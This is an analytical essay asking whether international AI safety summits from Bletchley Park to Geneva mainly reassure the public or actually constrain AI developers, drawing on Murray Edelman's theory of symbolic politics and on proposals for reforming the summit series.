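# Do international AI safety summits reassure the public more than they constrain AI developers?

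## The AI summits, and what it means to reassure or to constrain

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Geneva will host the fifth in June 2027. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with executives of AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Governments sign declarations at these meetings and developers usually make promises of their own, but there is no legal penalty for breaking either.

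Critics say the summits calm the public and leave developers free to do as they like. Defenders answer that governments are building up limits on developers in stages, and a third camp values the summits mainly for drawing attention to danger. On the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to safety promises that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said would "ensure the world's leading AI companies will provide transparency and accountability". The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), also quoted Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety. He welcomed the promises and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

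A viewer who believed Sunak's sentence had a reason to stop writing to her member of parliament about AI. Her stopping did little harm if the promises made models safer, but otherwise the summit removed some of the pressure that might have led to a law.

### The series so far

The summit's name has changed with each host. Britain held the "AI Safety Summit" to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The next summit, six months later, dropped "safety" from its title and was called the "AI Seoul Summit". President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted it to cover innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. France chose "AI Action Summit". *France's AI Action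 Summit* (2025), also by CSIS, interprets "action" as adoption of AI and says President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment. India chose "AI Impact Summit".

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list the states that signed. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the lists for Paris and New Delhi.

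| Summit | Host's aim | Who took part | What they agreed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Next steps for safe development of frontier AI | At most 100 people, from about 30 countries | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU); statement on safety testing (10 countries, the EU and 10 companies) | China joined the declaration but not the testing statement |
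| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusivity added | Leaders by video, ministers in person | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); ministers' statement (27 countries and the EU); Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies) | China is on neither list of states |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Adoption, investment and wider access | More than 1,000 people, from over 100 countries | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission) | The United States and the United Kingdom refused |
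| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI widely | About 118 countries | New Delhi Declaration (90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund); Frontier AI Impact Commitments (companies) | Some participating countries; the US, China and the UK all endorsed it |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society expected | Nothing yet | Not yet known |

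A country missing from a list of signatories has not always refused to sign. CSIS noted that the organisers of the Seoul summit invited China only to the ministers' meeting, although one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, signed the company commitments. In Paris, Britain and the United States openly refused to sign the summit statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions of national security. The United States, by CSIS's account, objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in the Times that Washington had also ruled out any mention of existential risk. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported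 that Vice President JD Vance told delegates too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi text, in which the signatories called nearly every initiative voluntary. The list had 86 countries and two international organisations when Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) appeared, and it has grown since. A long list is poor evidence of a strong commitment and may even suggest a weak one, since a text with few obligations is easier to sign.

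Attendance has also grown, which gives the summits a larger audience but may make them less able to bind the few companies that matter most. CSIS judged that France's larger guest list made consensus much harder to reach. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) puts attendance in India at about 118 countries, and NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports at least 20 heads of state and government. Attendees told NBC that the event was open to far more visitors than earlier summits but had fewer of the top leaders who make policy.

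No treaty or charter governs the summits. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from Oxford's Martin School, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) counted the regular meetings as a strength but recommended a small permanent staff and interim meetings to track progress on earlier promises. Eighteen months later, in an update with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal structures, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat. So a host can drop its predecessor's subject, and no permanent office checks at each summit whether signatories have kept the promises they made at the last one.

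Switzerland's plans for the 2027 Geneva summit follow the same pattern. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The council put the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to lead the work. Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society will be able to comment beforehand at "Road to Geneva" events, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

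Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department is leading preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit, wants it to emphasize participation by developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He thinks international governance of AI is good if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026), so binding rules look unlikely. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

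Geneva has already held another large AI meeting, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, in the same exhibition hall. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes that meeting, a G7 summit in France and a conference in Shanghai, all within about six weeks. None of these belongs to the series that began at Bletchley, though newspaper readers could easily confuse them. Having so many meetings close together also makes it harder to attribute a change in public opinion or in a company's behaviour to any one of them.

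### What a summit produces, and who can hold whom to it

A declaration is a promise among states. If a government signs and then does nothing, other signatories can complain and its own opposition can cite the text against it, but no court will hear the case. The governments at Bletchley wrote that companies building frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but the companies are not parties to the declaration and it does not bind them. A declaration can therefore constrain a developer only indirectly, when a government then passes a law, pays for inspectors or sets a condition on a contract.

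Company commitments do name the developers they apply to. The companies that signed in Seoul agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, explaining which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches an intolerable level of danger. Any journalist can check whether a company met that deadline. But the commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for missing it, so enforcement depends on the press, customers, employees and governments willing to threaten a law.

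Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before release, was an early trial of this arrangement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to such tests. It cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British testers access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

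Some commitments would hardly constrain anyone even if every signatory kept them. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reports that in New Delhi, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Indian firms promised to improve how they measure real-world use of AI and to test systems across languages and cultures. Both may be worth doing, but neither would require a developer to delay or withhold a model.

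Summits have also led governments to set up new bodies that still have staff and a budget after a summit ends. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, at Bletchley, and the United States announced one as well. By the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs. Ten countries and the EU then agreed that the institutes should work as a network, which the UK government said would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor incidents.

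An AI safety institute answers to the government that funds it, and that government can change its purpose, as Britain's did when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The institute has less power over developers, because it can test only what they choose to share unless a law compels access.

### Two definitions and a missing comparison

Reassurance here means a fall in public worry, or in public demand for action, caused by the appearance that somebody is handling a danger. A person may still fear AI but stop demanding action because they believe governments are now handling it, so pollsters have to ask about both.

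The best evidence on whether summits reassure the public would come from an experiment in which researchers show half of a random sample a news report about a summit and the other half an unrelated report, then ask everyone how worried they are and whether they want stricter laws. Polls that ask identical questions before and after a summit are weaker evidence but much easier to find. A minister's confident speech shows only that a government hoped to reassure the public.

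Constraint is a change that a developer makes to its own disadvantage and would not have made without the commitment. It could take the form of a postponed release, a finished model that a company withholds, or staff and computing power given to outside testers. Steps that a developer found convenient anyway do not count. The strongest evidence would be internal documents or testimony showing that a commitment changed a decision, but outsiders rarely see any.

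Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the summit. For example, OpenAI promised in Seoul to have a published safety framework, and it has one. But it had adopted that framework, the Preparedness Framework, the year before, as its vice president of global affairs pointed out in the UK government's press release. The framework is therefore not evidence of the summit's effect, unless OpenAI later made it stricter because of what it had signed.

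A company that had no framework and wrote one to meet the deadline would be better evidence, but not conclusive, because American voluntary commitments, a G7 code of conduct and new European law were all pushing in the same direction at the time.

The comparison is equally hard to make for public opinion. Worry might rise in the months after a summit because developers released more powerful models, even if the summit reassured people enough to keep it from rising further.

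The two effects are independent of each other, which leaves four possible results:

| | Worry or demand for action falls because of the summit | Worry and demand do not fall because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers bear a cost they would otherwise have avoided | A company holds back a model for outside tests, and voters who hear of it relax | A company accepts the tests, but few people hear of it or the news alarms them |
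| Developers carry on as they would have anyway | Voters see a signing and stop asking for a law | Delegates sign, few people notice, and releases go ahead on schedule |

The lower left cell is what political scientists call symbolic policy, a public measure that mainly affects what people believe is being done. One summit can fall in several cells if it changes one signatory's conduct but not another's, or reassures voters in the host country but goes unnoticed elsewhere.

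Judging whether summits reassure more than they constrain therefore takes two measurements, each compared with what would have happened without the summit. The results come in different units, so a six-week delay can't be subtracted from a five-point fall in worry. One rough way to compare them is to estimate what the lost public pressure would have achieved. Suppose a summit led three companies to publish testing policies but also weakened a campaign for a law that would have made outside tests compulsory. The summit then prevented more constraint than it created, unless no such law was in prospect, in which case the three policies were a gain. The estimate will always be uncertain, but it clarifies what the two sides have to argue about.

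Reassurance can also be deserved, when the danger has fallen at least as much as the worry. The leaders and companies at the Bletchley testing session announced a shared objective of "supporting public trust in AI safety", initially through more testing and research, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). If the tests had gone ahead and developers had fixed the problems they revealed, the public would have had good reason to worry less. But nearly six months later, three of the four developers were still withholding access, so anyone reassured by the prospect of outside testing had relaxed too soon.

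Even a precaution that significantly constrains a developer may barely reduce the danger, while reassuring the public much more than it should.

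## The view that summits mainly reassure

The theory behind the critics' case is about sixty years older than the AI summits. Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, developed it while studying how the United States regulated business. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he disputed the common explanation that some groups get their way in politics because everyone else is apathetic. Apathy is a state of mind that nobody can observe, unlike quiescence, his word for the absence of public pressure on an issue that affects the public. Edelman wanted to explain cases in which people are quiet because the government has already given them something that satisfies them, rather than because they do not care or think protest is hopeless.

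Edelman distinguished an interest in resources, which for him included freedom to act as well as goods, from an interest in symbols that reassure people a threat is under control. A government can give the resources to one group and the symbols to another, and neither will complain.

### How a public measure quiets people

Edelman's *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) illustrates this with gas and electricity prices. Households buy from a single supplier and fear that it will overcharge them, but they can't work out a fair price. The supplier knows its costs and has lawyers and accountants to argue its case. Under public pressure, the state sets up a commission to supervise prices. Households conclude that somebody is looking after them and turn to other things. The supplier then asks the commission for an increase and gets it. Edelman thought that if companies raised prices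 this often without any pretence of supervision, customers would protest in huge numbers and demand public ownership or strict regulation.

The commission therefore fails and also protects the supplier from something worse. Edelman made this claim, the most radical part of his theory, in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He wrote that antitrust law, banking controls and utility regulation let organised groups make "greater claims upon tangible resources" than they could without those laws. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes the passage on Econlib, calls the organised groups insiders and everyone else outsiders. Insiders are few, have precise information and want something specific. Outsiders are numerous and barely organised, and they respond to signs that somebody has brought a threat under control.

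Edelman also noticed that the more a part of a law changes who gets what, the less publicity it tends to receive. For example, he wrote that the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, was most emphatic about public service in decisions that let a few owners control more of an area's stations.

People accept a symbol in place of a remedy when they are anxious and cannot tell whether the remedy works. The effect disappears without that uncertainty. Residents who have asked for a traffic light, for example, know whether they have one. Edelman wrote that new civil rights laws reassured affluent liberals but did not comfort a Black man whom the police had arrested on false charges and beaten. Laws against pollution reassured people who feared ecological catastrophe, few of whom could judge whether anyone had the money or the will to enforce them.

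He observed that a president's popularity rises after a dramatic act whether or not the act succeeds, citing examples such as Richard Nixon's visits to China and Russia. He also considered most international arms and trade negotiations political rituals, which mainly win acceptance for outcomes that bargaining power has already settled.

Edelman had good grounds for saying that the laws did little, because economists and political scientists had found for decades that regulators tended to serve the companies they regulated. He had weaker evidence that the laws had calmed people. His claim about electricity customers depends on what they would have done without a commission, which he imagined rather than measured. He also drew on research into the "authoritarian personality" that other psychologists have criticised heavily.

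### What later scholars added

Edelman explained why a government might adopt a symbol, but said less about what happens inside an organisation that has adopted one. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) addressed this in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations take on the departments, policies and procedures that their society considers proper because doing so brings legitimacy and helps them survive, whether or not the procedures work. Having these procedures also helps protect organisations from accusations of negligence, but following them closely would often interfere with the work. So organisations let their daily work depart from the official structure, which scholars now call decoupling, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. Managers rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith".

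Organisations adopt safety and pollution programmes as public concern grows, and an AI developer's safety framework could be another example. Sincere people might write the framework and run its tests carefully while another part of the company sets the release date without consulting them. An outsider would learn little about whether this was happening from reading the framework, and would need to see what the company did when a test went badly.

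Germany's 1995 summer smog law provides some of the measurements that Edelman lacked for the theory. Summer smog is mainly ozone, which forms when strong sunlight acts on traffic and industrial fumes and can damage the lungs. In May 1993 Der Spiegel published an Emnid poll in which 72% of Germans supported banning traffic in cities once ozone passed a set limit. The car industry opposed even temporary speed limits, fearing a precedent for a general limit on the motorways. Parliament passed a law that did almost nothing about ozone, and press coverage of the problem then dropped abruptly.

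The sudden drop in coverage suggests that the law had something to do with it, because attention to environmental problems usually fades gradually. Coverage might still have dropped without the law, since the public eventually loses interest in most problems. *Public Attention, Political Action* (Newig, 2004) models how public attention to environmental issues rises and whether it moves in cycles. Newspaper articles are only a rough guide to what readers worry about, and this is one law in one country. The same country had also passed an effective law, the 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants, which made power stations cut the sulphur emissions that people blamed for dying forests.

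In *Symbolic environmental politics*, Barry and the political sociologist Ingolfur Blühdorn point out that many people who care about the environment are also attached to habits that damage it. A symbolic act, such as recycling bottles, lets them express the concern and keep the habits. Barry and Blühdorn call this "simulative politics" and describe it as self-deception throughout society. Blühdorn rejects the idea that a cynical elite simply deceives an innocent public. In an earlier article, he concluded that complaints about "merely symbolic" policy are questionable, since advanced consumer societies are determined to keep the way of life that an effective policy would threaten.

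This matters for AI because much of the public also benefits from the technology. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day, and whose pension fund owns shares in the company that built it, may be glad to hear that governments are managing the dangers. If so, a journalist who exposed a summit as empty would change fewer minds than Edelman's account suggests.

### The case against the AI summits

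AI meets both of Edelman's conditions. People worry about it, and hardly anyone outside the developers can judge whether a new model is dangerous or a safety test is any good. The developers are few and well organised, and the resource, in Edelman's sense, that they most want from governments is the freedom to train and release models on their own schedule.

A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said the dangers of AI should rank with pandemics and nuclear weapons, but that his government would not "rush to regulate", according to the Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023). Critics of the summits start from this mismatch between the threat he described and his modest response.

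Many critics found the Bletchley Declaration empty. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judged it "good optics, less substance" in *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment or largely symbolic* (2023) quoted a verdict that the declaration was an unstructured list of concerns and might be largely symbolic until it was turned into regulation. The magazine added that the agreement on testing might have no real enforcement power because it was voluntary.

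Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology companies, set out the reasoning more fully at the summit in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023). She welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but said the agreement would remain "fragile" until legislators wrote it into national law. She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits. She also asked whether the testers had enough access and legal protection, and she wanted enforceable consequences when they found something harmful. Without such consequences, a testing agreement would be the kind of structure Meyer and Rowan described, which an organisation can honour in full without altering its work.

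Other critics were more concerned with who took part. More than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, signed an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that they called the summit a "closed door event" at which the corporations that build frontier AI were also seeking to shape its rules. In the Guardian article *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, von Thun and a colleague warned governments to legislate rather than let the big technology companies take the lead.

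The open letter also objected to the summit's focus on remote existential risks, which its signatories thought drew attention away from people who were already losing jobs to an algorithm or being unfairly profiled when they applied for a loan. *Techstrong.ai* reported a related complaint in *Bletchley Declaration deemed more show than substance*, that a focus on the long term would let companies delay effective regulation. This argument is hard to square with Edelman's, because talk of extinction is hardly reassuring. The two are compatible if a summit first raises fear of a distant danger and then shows leaders dealing with it, while nobody asks about present harms. The people already suffering those harms would be the hardest to reassure, like the man in Edelman's example whom the police had beaten.

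The letter's signatories asked for an equal seat at the table, but a seat might also quiet them. *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* (Edelman, 1975) argues that describing dealings between authorities and low-status groups as joint participation, rather than as conflict, leads to quiescence. This doesn't always happen, as Kak used a seat at Bletchley to criticise the organisers. Still, the much larger guest lists in Paris and New Delhi don't refute the view that summits mainly reassure, and could even make it more plausible.

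The promises that companies made in Seoul are harder to criticize because they were more specific. The columnist Parmy Olson credited Bletchley and Seoul with definite commitments on testing, and used the word "platitudes" only for Paris. She reported that Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, thought the Paris summit should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to run safety tests before release and share the results. On this argument, a voluntary promise can be a reasonable start, but it becomes reassurance if governments keep treating it as enough.

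The hosts of the Paris summit gave safety little prominence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, described companies' safety frameworks being presented in hotels around the city and discussion of the international scientific report being held in a back room. Delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Meanwhile President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The industry gained resources, as Edelman would expect, but his theory concerns governments that appear to protect people from a danger. The Paris organisers mostly played the danger down, so if the summit calmed anyone, it did so in a different way.

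The New Delhi summit comes closer to Edelman's pattern of publicity. It produced the longest list of signatories so far, but almost everything in the text they signed was voluntary. It did not establish the more concrete oversight that Olson had wanted from the next summit after Paris, or the requirements that Tegmark had wanted.

### What should happen if the critics are right

The claim that summits mainly reassure has consequences that researchers can check.

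| If summits mainly reassure | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People who hear about a summit worry less about AI, or want new laws less, than similar people who do not | Hearing about it changes nothing, or makes people more worried |
| Politicians and journalists praise vague promises, and the costliest ones get little coverage | The promises that cost developers most get the most attention |
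| Developers release the same models on the same dates | A developer delays or withholds a model because of something it signed |
| Developers publish safety frameworks but keep outsiders from checking them | Outside testers get real access and their findings change decisions |
| Calm is greatest among people who know AI only from the news | People whom AI has harmed directly are just as reassured |
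| Binding laws lose momentum after a summit | Legislators use a summit's promises as the basis of a law |

The critics' view requires most of the left-hand column to be true, because if developers carried on as before and nobody felt calmer, the summits would simply have failed.

In studying public opinion, Edelman was less interested in a single poll than in how its results would change after, say, a president's televised trip to China. Edelman (1968), in *Public Policy and Political Violence*, warned that surveys often create opinions in people who had none until an interviewer asked. He noted that in 1964, 74% of Minnesotans favoured prayer in public schools, and well over half of them also approved of a Supreme Court ruling against prescribing it. So a large majority for "regulating AI" in one poll is little evidence of what a summit did. Climate summits have a longer history than AI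 summits, so they offer better opportunities to compare opinion before and after.

### Objections

In City A.M.'s *'Doom mongering' Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*, the British minister for AI said he did not want "regulatory capture", in which the largest AI companies come to control the rules meant for them. There is no obvious reason to doubt him, and outsiders can rarely prove what a politician intended. Edelman's theory doesn't require bad faith, though, since officials like to be reassured too. He wrote that misleading symbols "need not be deliberately deceptive", and that the most powerful ones come from people who believe in them. Critics made a separate accusation to The Next Web, that big technology companies had manipulated the declaration. To support it, they would need evidence such as early drafts with the companies' changes marked.

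A more serious worry is that the theory can explain any outcome. In 2010 Kling applied it to Elizabeth Warren, who was helping to set up a new American agency to protect borrowers. He thought she offered the public symbolic reassurance while the banks kept the real benefits. When a reader asked why, in that case, the banks were fighting her, another suggested that they might only be pretending to. If that answer is allowed, no evidence could count against the theory.

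Edelman himself said that many government acts have clear effects, and the German ordinance on power stations is an example. In the *Implications and conclusions* of *After Greenwashing*, a book on companies' environmental claims, Frances Bowen likewise sets out to distinguish harmful symbols from those that could help to coordinate real improvements. The safest course is to decide beforehand what would count as substance. A developer's costs are a better guide than its complaints, because people also fight over pure symbols. Scholars whom Edelman cites explained Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, partly as a contest over which social groups deserved respect. The United States refused to sign a Paris statement that Olson thought did almost nothing. RUSI reported wide speculation that the wording on diversity was part of the reason, while Olson suspected worry about China. The refusal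 is therefore weak evidence that the statement would have constrained anyone.

Symbols can also alarm people. Edelman devoted much of his 1973 paper to this, arguing that people rise up when they come to believe that a threat is growing and that those behind it are hostile. A prime minister who compares AI to nuclear weapons might easily produce that belief. Boussaguet and Faucher, in *Symbolic Policy* (2024), add that an audience may miss a symbol or take it to mean something its author didn't intend. The theory alone therefore can't settle whether a viewer of the Bletchley coverage came away thinking "this is dangerous" or "they are dealing with it".

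Some scholars accept that symbols calm people and see little wrong with that. Boussaguet and Faucher studied European governments' responses to Covid-19 in 2020 and France's response to the terrorist attacks of 2015. They conclude that leaders' symbolic acts foster reassurance and solidarity, but concede that such effects are hard to demonstrate. Thurman Arnold, an American lawyer whose work Edelman drew on, wrote scathingly about the symbolism of antitrust law and then took charge of enforcing it. Samuels, in *Legal Realism and the Burden of Symbolism*, explains that Arnold thought symbols were useful and was quite comfortable using them to change behaviour. The organisation theorists March and Olsen held that symbolic language helps bind a society together. Eriksen (1987), in *Symbols, Stratagems, and Legitimacy in Political Analysis*, objected that their view neglects whether those in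 power can justify what they do.

The argument that reassuring the public is harmless is strongest in an emergency. In the days after a terrorist attack, panic does damage of its own, and a government may have little else to offer. AI is different because Kak and Tegmark want a law, and legislators seldom pass one against a well-organised industry unless the public is pressing them. Calming the public therefore makes such a law less likely.

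Barry and Blühdorn suggest a better defence of symbolic acts, that they can sustain political momentum until governments know more or have more support. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar argument in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, saying that Bletchley had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". That defence holds only if governments used the time they gained. Kak had already named a fair test of this, namely whether legislators made the testing compulsory.

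## The view that summits constrain in stages, and the view that they raise the alarm

Defenders of the summits mostly accept Kak's test but want more time before anyone applies it. They see a voluntary promise as an early step that makes the next one easier for governments to take and harder for developers to refuse, and they do not expect a two-day meeting to produce a law. Others value the summits as a warning, and consider one a success if it leads governments and voters to take the danger more seriously, whatever the companies promised.

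### How a promise might harden into a rule

Velasco and colleagues made the fullest case for gradual constraint in their memo of January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. They argued that regular meetings had created a rhythm that held governments and companies to account. Their example was the promise companies made in Seoul to present safety frameworks in Paris. A company can put off an undated promise indefinitely, but once ministers and journalists expect results by a set date, the chief executive has to assign someone to the work.

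*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, describes an intermediate checkpoint, a November 2024 conference at which companies reported on their unfinished frameworks. The British AI Safety Institute held it with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research group that published the article. Dennis and colleagues wanted the summits to become the main place where companies account for such promises. They thought a gap of six to nine months between summits might suit the speed of AI, though heads of government can't easily meet that often. Bletchley and Seoul were about six months apart. The gap grew to nine months before Paris and twelve before New Delhi, and it will be sixteen before Geneva, so any deadline that depends on the next summit has become weaker.

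A signed text also gives critics and legislators something to quote. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, written between the Seoul and Paris summits, compares the Seoul commitments with earlier ones the White House obtained from AI companies. The White House text was more specific about several things, such as deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses and marking AI-generated content. But only the Seoul text committed companies to state what level of danger they would find intolerable and not to deploy a model that exceeded it. A journalist can therefore hold a company to its own limit. However, each company sets that limit itself, and a generous limit does not constrain it.

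Governments that don't believe in a danger will not regulate it, and Martin noticed at Bletchley a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" over what the danger was, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The international scientific report that Bengio leads was one attempt to narrow such disagreement through shared science. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that groups led by scientists can take some of the politics out of a dispute and build trust between rival countries. Bengio's report is modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, and Brookings doubted that such a slow method could keep up with AI. The report also can't narrow disagreement with a government that won't take part, and the United States did not back it, according to Chatham House.

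New bodies are meant to continue the work between summits. Brookings considered the AI safety institutes the most concrete result of the first two summits. It noted that the American institute had signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI, but that the institutes were not regulators. Velasco and colleagues claim that the summits also empowered safety teams inside the companies. A researcher who wants to delay a release could, for example, remind the chief executive of what he signed. They name no company or decision to support this claim, and outsiders have almost no way to check it.

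In the staged view, law is the last stage. According to Velasco and colleagues, the summit commitments formed a basis for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Brookings was more cautious about the United States, where it thought domestic politics would probably decide whether voluntary promises became binding. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 after the legislature passed it.

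Dennis and colleagues respond to critics who question why governments should begin with promises. They argue that asking for too much too soon can drive participants away, and that holding companies to existing promises may matter more than obtaining stronger ones. They also think the summits may have saved years compared with the usual way of building an international institution. Climate diplomacy began with a treaty, whose secretariat then organised the yearly conferences. The AI summits started with the conferences and may or may not acquire a permanent structure. Velasco and colleagues call this a "reverse" path. It is easy to start on, but they expect harder negotiations later if governments decide they want rules and permanent staff.

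These sources are less independent than they look. Four of the five people who wrote the GovAI article also co-wrote the Oxford memo. Two of the memo's other authors worked at Google DeepMind, and organisers of earlier summits attended the workshop behind the memo. These people know things about the summits that critics do not, but they also have more reason to view the summits favourably.

If summits constrain in stages, later promises would be more specific or more demanding than earlier ones. Hosts would ask what became of the last round of promises, testers would get better access, and legislators would reuse the wording of the pledges. Evidence against this view would include a deadline that passed without the host asking companies whether they met it, a weaker text that followed a stronger one, or a law that legislators would have written without any summit.

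The official programme in Paris had no session for companies to report on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Companies' promises in New Delhi added nothing to the limits on danger agreed in Seoul. Defenders of the summits can fairly reply that the work had moved by then to the institutes and to legislatures, but that means the summits themselves stopped putting pressure on companies after about fifteen months.

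### Proposals for repairing the series

Velasco and colleagues conceded most of this in July 2026, when they wrote that the summit series' informal, host-led arrangements limit its long-term effect on policy. Eighteen months earlier they had praised the series for managing without a formal framework.

Both papers' main remedy is to split each summit into two tracks. In the 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues, Track 1 would deal only with the governance of the most advanced AI. Its members might be the EU and fifteen leading countries, including the United States and China, with the big developers as participants or observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover AI's public benefits, on an agenda chosen by the host. Countries would bid two years ahead to host, and hosting would rotate between regions. The previous, current and next hosts would work together, and a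 committee of Track 1 countries would maintain a multi-year plan.

The 2026 update again calls for two tracks, along with a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings to complement the summits. Velasco and colleagues worry that growing public involvement will otherwise come at the expense of work on frontier AI. Governments have now named hosts as far ahead as 2028, which is an improvement.

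Under this plan, a committee would have set the safety agenda in Paris, and the French government could not easily have dropped the companies' progress reports. But hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produces. Even according to the 2025 memo, the main obstacle is political will, which no secretariat can supply. Two tracks might even worsen the problem Edelman described, because television would show the large, hopeful public event while a few governments and developers negotiated elsewhere. Publishing what each developer reported to Track 1 would reduce that risk.

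Other proposals differ mainly over how many people should take part. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, thought that combining extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth in one summit would weaken the results on all of them. He wanted separate channels for safety and security, beginning with cooperation between Britain and the United States. Campos and Touzet would try two tracks first and set up a new forum if that failed. Chatham House also favours small gatherings of experts or neighbouring countries, which would work out solutions and take them to a large summit later.

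Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, want more outsiders in the main proceedings. They ask the Swiss hosts to involve civil society groups in designing the agenda, help with the cost of visiting Geneva, and choose dates that suit people from different regions. The New Delhi summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

A small group can agree on more, and an outsider is more likely to embarrass a company that has broken its commitments. The two aims are compatible if a small group negotiates and somebody else checks the results in public. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI offers to do this by tracking progress on what companies and governments agreed at every summit so far. Partnership on AI is a non-profit founded by large technology companies, so others will need to check its verdicts on those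 companies.

### Summits as an alarm

"Agenda-setting" is political scientists' term for how a subject gets onto the short list of things that officials and voters think need a decision. Ministers have little time, and a subject that sounds absurd rarely gets on the list. For years, the idea that AI might end humanity sounded absurd coming from a minister. A summit can change that without producing any rules. Once a prime minister has raised the subject and other governments have signed a text about it, a civil servant can write a briefing on it without risking her reputation, and a journalist can ask the opposition for its policy.

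Chace wrote in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety* that "the taboo is broken". He said that no country's leader had publicly raised AI as an existential risk until the weeks around the summit, and he considered this change its lasting legacy. He admitted that the Bletchley Declaration is vague about remedies and never uses the word "existential", though it does refer to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He thought it unreasonable to expect one event both to raise such a question for the first time and to answer it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, similarly argues that Bletchley was unique in at least implicitly accepting that the companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence.

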